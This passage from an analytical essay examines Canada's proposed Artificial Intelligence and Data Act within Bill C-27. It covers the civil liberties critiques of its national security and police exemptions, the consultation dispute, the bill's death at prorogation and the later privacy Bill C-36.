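The second part mattered because it also covered the companies that supply these agencies. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group told the industry committee that a company could build a tool for CSIS without assessing it for harm or bias. He asked what would happen if someone leaked or stole such a tool, or sold it abroad. A separate agency has reviewed the work of CSIS and CSE since 2019, so he overstated the problem when he said these systems would face no independent oversight. But that agency does not set standards for the companies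 that sell to CSIS and CSE.

Section 3(2) did not mention police. The RCMP fell outside AIDA because it is a government institution. City and provincial forces fell outside because AIDA's duties covered only international and interprovincial trade, which does not include a detective running a suspect's photo through a database.

### The CCLA's cases

Konikoff told the committee that national security agencies often carry out their public mandates with "privately acquired" AI. The brief argues that this makes it pointless to regulate the private sector alone, and it relies on three cases:

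- Clearview AI, an American company, unlawfully collected 3 billion images of faces from social networking sites, and Canadian police forces used its product.
- The RCMP used "on-device investigation tools", which are programs that police covertly install on a phone or computer to collect data. A parliamentary committee studied the practice.
- The immigration department revoked a Black African woman's refugee status, and the misuse of facial recognition played a role.

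Clearview is the best of the three examples, because police directly used data that a private company had collected unlawfully. Clearview was selling across a border, so AIDA could have applied to the company, though not to its police customers, which means the act covered more here than the brief suggests. The RCMP case is weaker, since the brief doesn't explain what makes these tools AI. The refugee case shows how much a bad match can harm someone, but it concerns a government department's decision, which public-sector law would normally handle.

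McSorley raised a related problem in the CPPA that the brief leaves out. Sections 47 and 48 let a company collect, use or disclose personal information without consent if it "suspects that the information relates to" national security, defence or international affairs. Under section 48, the company could act on its own initiative. Section 45, by contrast, required "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information related to a breach of the law. McSorley conceded to the committee's chair that PIPEDA already had the lower threshold, so Bill C-27 would have continued an existing weakness.

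### The government's case

The government had a reasonable argument for treating its own institutions separately. They must respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which generally doesn't bind businesses, and they have their own privacy statute. The CCLA itself acknowledged the precedent for separate privacy laws. Federal institutions that use AI must also follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

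The directive is a much weaker safeguard than a statute because the government can change it without asking Parliament. It also deals with automated decisions, and a face search that gives an investigator a list of possible suspects may not count as one, even if it leads to an arrest.

The government also had a constitutional argument for the exemptions. AIDA relied on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, while the provinces are responsible for municipal institutions and the administration of justice. Parliament would have had trouble using a trade law to regulate how city police run investigations. This doesn't explain the exemptions for the RCMP, CSIS or CSE, which are all federal.

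The minister stressed in the amendments that AIDA would apply to companies that sold high-impact systems to police, courts and health authorities. Andrey called this a "double standard", because the developer of a police tool would have duties but the public servants using it would not. The Bloc MP Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay asked Konikoff what prevented Parliament from covering both sectors. Konikoff did not address the constitutional argument, saying only that the bill did not go far enough.

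### One product, three buyers

Suppose a company sells the same facial recognition product to a mall owner that operates in several provinces, to a city police force and to CSIS. The mall owner wants to spot people on a list of suspected shoplifters, while the police and CSIS want to identify people in photographs. Under the amended version of AIDA, the duties would have been roughly as follows.

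| Buyer | Seller's duties under AIDA | Buyer's duties under AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mall owner | Assess and reduce risks, test the safeguards, allow for human oversight, supply a manual | Reduce risks in use, keep humans overseeing the system, publish a description, stop and report if it causes serious harm |
| City police | The same | None of the operating duties |
| CSIS | None for a product under CSIS's direction or control | None |

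The mall's duties depended on how it used the product. Using it to identify people without their consent made the system high-impact, but using it only to estimate shoppers' age and gender, as Cadillac Fairview did, might not have.

AIDA would not have required the police force to follow the manual it received, though the Charter and provincial law would still have applied. If the seller had run the system for the police as an online service, the seller might have had the operating duties.

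If the mall bought the product before CSIS did, CSIS might have benefited, because the seller would have had to assess the product before first making it available. But that assessment need not have covered intelligence work. The exemption would have mattered most for a tool that a company built specially for CSIS, since no earlier sale would have triggered an assessment.

Recommendation 20 would have deleted section 3(2), as McSorley also proposed. This would have improved the bill by bringing the company building the special tool under AIDA. But CSIS would have remained exempt under section 3(1), which the brief does not cite. The RCMP and the immigration department, the public bodies in two of the brief's three cases, would also have remained exempt.

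Recommendation 21 would have added the public sector to AIDA's purpose clause, but a purpose clause can't override an explicit exclusion. Recommendation 22 was for Parliament to amend language "throughout the bill" to account for public bodies, which on a generous reading includes section 3(1) and the limit to interprovincial trade. The three recommendations were clearly meant to cover government use, but as written they would not reliably have done so. Parliament would have had to repeal or narrow section 3(1) and write operating duties for federal agencies, and covering city police would probably have required provincial legislation.

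Extending the Act to public-sector AI would also have required a different regulator, since otherwise an official in the industry department would have had to audit an intelligence service. Andrey warned that a commissioner inside that department was badly placed to oversee government uses of AI, and said that fixing this would "not be an easy amendment job".

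## Repair AIDA or start again: the campaign, the bill's death and the laws proposed since

### The petition and the open letter

A law that needed this much rewriting might have been easier to replace, but the CCLA's campaign began by asking for changes. In July 2023 the association launched a petition titled "AI Regulation Needs to Put Human Rights First", which Konikoff and colleagues later attached to their brief. Its text treated fears of "a killer robot takeover" as possibly far-fetched and concentrated on disinformation, job losses and biased decisions. People who signed it asked for revisions to AIDA that would:

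1. put individuals' privacy ahead of commercial interests
2. define high-impact systems, and count biometric data as sensitive
3. make businesses and public bodies tell people when and how they use AI
4. move oversight from the minister to the Privacy Commissioner
5. give the commissioner more money for this work
6. bring Canada into line with international practice, such as the EU's AI Act
7. suspend the use of facial recognition in Canadian industries until there was a solid set of rules for it
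8. increase transparency and oversight of AI in national security and government purchasing

The brief makes no recommendation on funding the commissioner or on suspending facial recognition. The omission of facial recognition is surprising because so many of the brief's examples involve it. However, the brief's proposal to copy the EU's banned category would have covered some uses.

The petition had more than 6,500 signatures when the CCLA filed the brief in September, and Konikoff told the industry committee in November that it had passed 8,000. He and his co-authors offered the signatures as evidence that the public wanted stronger AI rules. The signatures are weak evidence of public opinion in a country of 40 million, because only people who already agreed had a reason to sign.

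On 25 September 2023, the day before the industry committee began its study, 45 organizations and experts published an open letter asking Champagne to separate AIDA from Bill C-27. They argued that Parliament could not study AI properly inside a privacy bill and, according to Global News, that a split would give members time to work on the privacy provisions. They also listed the minimum changes they wanted if Champagne refused. A CCLA press release summarizes their main requests. Most of these also appear in the brief, but a commitment to consult far more people outside the industry does not.

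In the press release, Konikoff said that AIDA was "at risk of lagging behind the times before it can meet the present". Two weeks earlier, the brief had used almost the same sentence about the whole of Bill C-27.

### What Konikoff asked for at the hearing

Several witnesses also held a press conference on the day of the November hearing. According to *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* (Khan, 2023), Konikoff named three priorities there: stronger protection for privacy and equality rights, better rules for sensitive information such as biometrics, and fewer exceptions to consent. He took the same three to the committee. All three were amendments, and the last two mainly concerned the CPPA. He mentioned a restart only at the end of his opening statement, saying that if Parliament would not scrap, reset or separate AIDA, the act needed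 "fundamental rethinking".

Konikoff was blunter when members questioned him. When he scored AIDA, he said that the CCLA's mandate was to look at fundamental rights and privacy, and that the act was "a failure on both fronts" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology). Sharon Polsky gave it one to one and a half. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia scored it "between a three and an undeciphered symbol", because nobody knew what the final version would contain. The witnesses heard one another's answers, so their scores were not independent.

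The brief proposes 13 amendments to AIDA, but seven weeks later its lead author was leaning towards starting over. The two positions are consistent if amendment was the fallback. The brief leaves open the option of scrapping AIDA, and its closing pages say that Canada needs a robust framework for AI "and AIDA is not it". Many other critics were hedging in the same way. *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that some civil society groups were concentrating on improvements because many MPs seemed willing to keep the bill moving. Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University, by contrast, wanted the government to replace AIDA with a new law.

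But the brief doesn't make clear which option the CCLA preferred. Its executive summary "strongly recommends" amendment, and it never makes a case for scrapping the act. An MP who had read only the brief could reasonably have concluded that the CCLA would accept a much-amended AIDA. The fallback also had a tactical disadvantage, because Champagne could accept some of the amendments and then argue that the improved bill should go ahead, which is roughly what he did in November.

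Konikoff's view that the CPPA did not need a restart is easier to defend. Unlike AIDA, which had no predecessor, the CPPA was a second attempt to replace an existing law, so members had something to compare it with.

### Keeping the law up to date

The brief's last recommendation, number 23, was that Parliament review AIDA periodically and that the act require annual reporting. Konikoff and colleagues pointed out how much AI had changed since the government tabled the bill in June 2022. Generative AI had become popular, and in August 2023 the industry department had published plans for a voluntary code of practice for it.

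The recommendation was partly a reply to the government's argument for leaving so much to regulations. If Parliament reviewed the act regularly, it could put the main definitions in the statute without fixing them for decades. The authors admitted that this "may seem cumbersome". They did not say how often Parliament should review the act, but Hatfield later suggested a first review within two years of the bill taking effect and yearly reports to Parliament from the AI commissioner. The annual report in Champagne's amendments partly met the recommendation.

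A duty to review a law does not make Parliament change it. PIPEDA requires a parliamentary review of its privacy rules every five years, but Parliament has not replaced them in 25 years. Even with regular reviews, AIDA would have needed regulations for technical details. The reviews would have been most useful for the parts that belonged in the statute, such as the definition of harm.

### More than 300 meetings

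All the speakers at the November press conference complained about a lack of consultation. The government said it had consulted extensively. Champagne told the industry committee in September 2023 that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society. At the hearing on 2 November, the Liberal MP Iqwinder Gaheer said the bill had gone through "so much consultation over four years".

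The industry department later gave a journalist the full list, which has 315 meetings between June 2022 and September 2023. Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada's AI legislation* reports how often some of the participants appear on it:

| Participant | Times listed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner | 15 |
| Canadian Bankers Association | 12 |
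| Canadian Marketing Association | 12 |
| The three national AI research institutes, combined | 11 |
| Amazon | 6 |
| Canadian Human Rights Commission | 2 |

The department also pointed to meetings with human rights groups and researchers, including Tim McSorley's coalition, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), so it had not excluded its critics completely. But two meetings with the Canadian Human Rights Commission are very few for an act that took its definition of bias from the Canadian Human Rights Act.

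The list also starts in the month Champagne tabled the bill, so it is not evidence against the complaint that outsiders had no chance to comment on AIDA before then, when changing its basic design would have been easiest. Gaheer's four years must have included earlier work on privacy reform, because AIDA had been public for less than a year and a half. The CCLA said in its petition that the government had made AIDA "with virtually no consultation", which seems fair for the period before June 2022.

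Private meetings also reach only the people whom officials invite or who know to ask. Bianca Wylie of Digital Public, a digital governance group, asked, "What about a nurse or a teacher?" The Assembly of First Nations told the industry committee that the government owed First Nations a nation-to-nation consultation and had not held one. It warned that First Nations would probably sue if the government did not meet its obligations, and that a court might suspend the law. If it was right, skipping the consultation might not have saved any time.

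### The case against waiting

Champagne argued that a delay would significantly harm Canadians. In the letter with his amendments, he wrote that without AIDA, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". Privacy and human rights laws already applied to some uses of AI, but he was right that Canada had no general AI law. In the spring of 2024 it had only a voluntary code for generative AI, which 23 organizations had signed.

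Sam Andrey of the Dais argued for repairing the act. He told the committee that only about 4% of Canadian businesses were using AI, and that small companies without lawyers would be more willing to buy AI products if a law assured them the products were safe. He liked the act's wide scope. He agreed with Konikoff about many of AIDA's faults and criticized its enforcement model most, including its lack of protection for whistle-blowers, but he thought Parliament could fix these problems.

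Konikoff had no timetable when Tony Van Bynen asked how long a restart would take. McSorley replied that he believed the minister had said AIDA's regulations would take until 2025 anyway, and asked why the government could not use that time to consult the public and write a better act. Others questioned the hurry. Hatfield worried that if Canada legislated before larger countries had settled their rules, it could become an "AI dumping ground" for practices that the United States and the EU did not allow. Teresa Scassa told Hemmadi there was "no prize" for being first.

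McSorley's reply makes the drawbacks of a restart look smaller, but it leaves out part of the work. A new bill would have had to go through Parliament, and Bill C-27 had taken ten months just to get from introduction to approval in principle. The new act would then have needed its own regulations, though fewer if Parliament had put the main definitions in the statute. A restart in late 2023 would more likely have produced working rules in 2026 or 2027 than in 2025. Whether the wait was worthwhile depended on how much protection the amended AIDA would have given in the meantime. For some uses of AI, such as hiring software, it would have given a fair amount.

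### The call for withdrawal and the end of the bill

On 24 April 2024 nearly 60 organizations, companies and experts, including the CCLA, asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA from Bill C-27, consult the public and introduce a better version. *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (Just Peace Advocates, 2024) also lists the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a right-leaning think tank, and the Response Marketing Association as signatories, so the opposition was no longer confined to groups that campaign on rights.

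The signatories now also objected to how the government was revising AIDA. On the first day of the committee's study, Champagne had promised a major rewrite, but the full text did not arrive until two months later. Some groups had to redo their submissions, and others had no formal chance to comment on the new version. This strengthened the case for withdrawal, because much of the earlier testimony addressed wording that the minister no longer defended.

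They also objected to the budget. The government had set aside about $2 billion to stimulate the AI industry and $5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner's office, about an eighth of what the Privacy Commissioner's office receives. On that budget, the AI and Data Commissioner would have struggled to carry out audits, even with the powers in Champagne's amendments.

Speaking for the CCLA, executive director Noa Mendelsohn Aviv called AIDA "a disaster for privacy and human rights". The release does not quote Konikoff, who was to start at the University of Alberta that July. Some of the signatories still had a fallback, a package of minimum amendments they had endorsed in March.

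Bill C-27, including AIDA, died on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice. Trudeau announced the same day that he would resign. Prorogation ends a session, along with any government bills that have not become law. The industry committee had not finished its work on the bill, and nobody had withdrawn AIDA. An election followed in April.

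That was the immediate cause, but the bill was vulnerable because it had spent two and a half years in the House of Commons. In the spring of 2024, Hatfield partly blamed the Conservatives, who he said were trying to delay almost all legislation so that the government would have fewer achievements to show. The signatories of the April letter blamed Champagne for a "hasty, confusing, and rushed" process. Both explanations are plausible, since the Liberals had no majority and the promised rewrite gave the committee more to study. The campaign for withdrawal contributed much less to the delay, since fifteen months had passed before the first open letter and the first hearing.

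Keeping the two subjects in one bill did hurt the privacy reform, which died along with AIDA. If Champagne had separated them in 2023, as the open letter asked, the CPPA might have become law, though members also disagreed about the tribunal and the consent exceptions. A restarted AI law would probably not have been ready in time. Hatfield had estimated that a summer of consultation could produce amended legislation by the end of 2024 or early 2025, about when Parliament shut down.

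### What Konikoff and the CCLA have said since

Konikoff does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill's death or on what should replace AIDA. According to his University of Alberta profile, he recently completed his project on police facial recognition. He teaches a course in surveillance studies.

The CCLA has continued to campaign on the subject without him. On 28 May 2025 it joined 13 other civil society groups in calling for an overhaul of Canada's approach to digital policy. That October OpenMedia (2025) cited an open letter urging the government to reintroduce a privacy law for business promptly and extend it to federal political parties. In 2023 Konikoff had also wanted to keep the bill's privacy law, the CPPA, but start over on AIDA. In March 2026 ICLMG (2026) still warned that a lack of AI regulation could seriously harm people's rights and livelihoods.

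### Bill C-36

The government brought back privacy reform on 15 June 2026, when Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled Bill C-36. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It is part of the national AI strategy, "AI for All" (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). The government hopes that people who have more control over their data will trust AI tools more and use them more. Andrey had argued in 2023 that an AI law would encourage adoption, but the government is now relying on a privacy law to do so.

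Bill C-36 recognizes privacy as a fundamental right, as the CCLA's first recommendation had asked of Bill C-27. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomes this, but the day after Solomon tabled the bill, the CCLA called the recognition "purely rhetorical" because other provisions make commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in applying the law. Konikoff had commended Champagne for offering the same recognition in the CPPA. If the CCLA is right about Bill C-36, its 2023 recommendation asked for too little, because it would have added the right to the purpose clause without stating that the right took priority.

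The two groups also differ on consent. OpenMedia says that the bill strengthens consent and the right to have data deleted, while the CCLA says that the deletion right mostly restates existing law. Tamir Israel, who now runs Konikoff's old program, objects that businesses could ignore consent requirements and keep data indefinitely if they had "superficially de-identified" it. The bill also has broad exceptions for business activities, which were Konikoff's main complaint about consent in 2023. The government seems to have changed its position on them very little.

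Enforcement would be stronger in some ways. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, puts the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts it at $25 million or 5%. The CPPA had the same two levels, so the higher one is probably for the most serious breaches. The bill would also allow appeals to the Federal Court, which would give the CCLA the route to a judge that it wanted.

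The CCLA's petition would have made the Privacy Commissioner responsible for AI as well as privacy. Bill C-36 would instead transfer enforcement of privacy law for business from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission, whose members cabinet would appoint. OpenMedia objects that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Konikoff and his co-authors had made the same objection to AIDA's regulator. In 2023 it did not apply to the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of ministers, so on this point the new bill is worse than the CPPA.

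Bill C-36 does not revive AIDA's duties. The CCLA considers a transparency measure for algorithmic decisions one of the bill's improvements, but finds no effective protection against harmful AI systems. A company with a biased hiring tool might have to tell applicants something about how it reached its decisions, but it would apparently have no duty to look for the bias. Even the tabled version of AIDA would have required the company to do so if the tool counted as high-impact.

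The bill, which governs private companies, also does little about public bodies. The CCLA complains that it includes no transparency or oversight measures for police who rely on the data those companies hold. Federal political parties would also remain outside meaningful privacy rules, an exemption that Hatfield called an "embarrassing Canada original" in 2023.

When Parliament returned in September 2026, Bill C-36 had not passed, and Rijo expected Parliament to decide during the fall session whether to pass it. Even if it passes, people may wait years for its protections. Michael Geist estimates that the law would take effect in about 2030, according to Parliament Audit.
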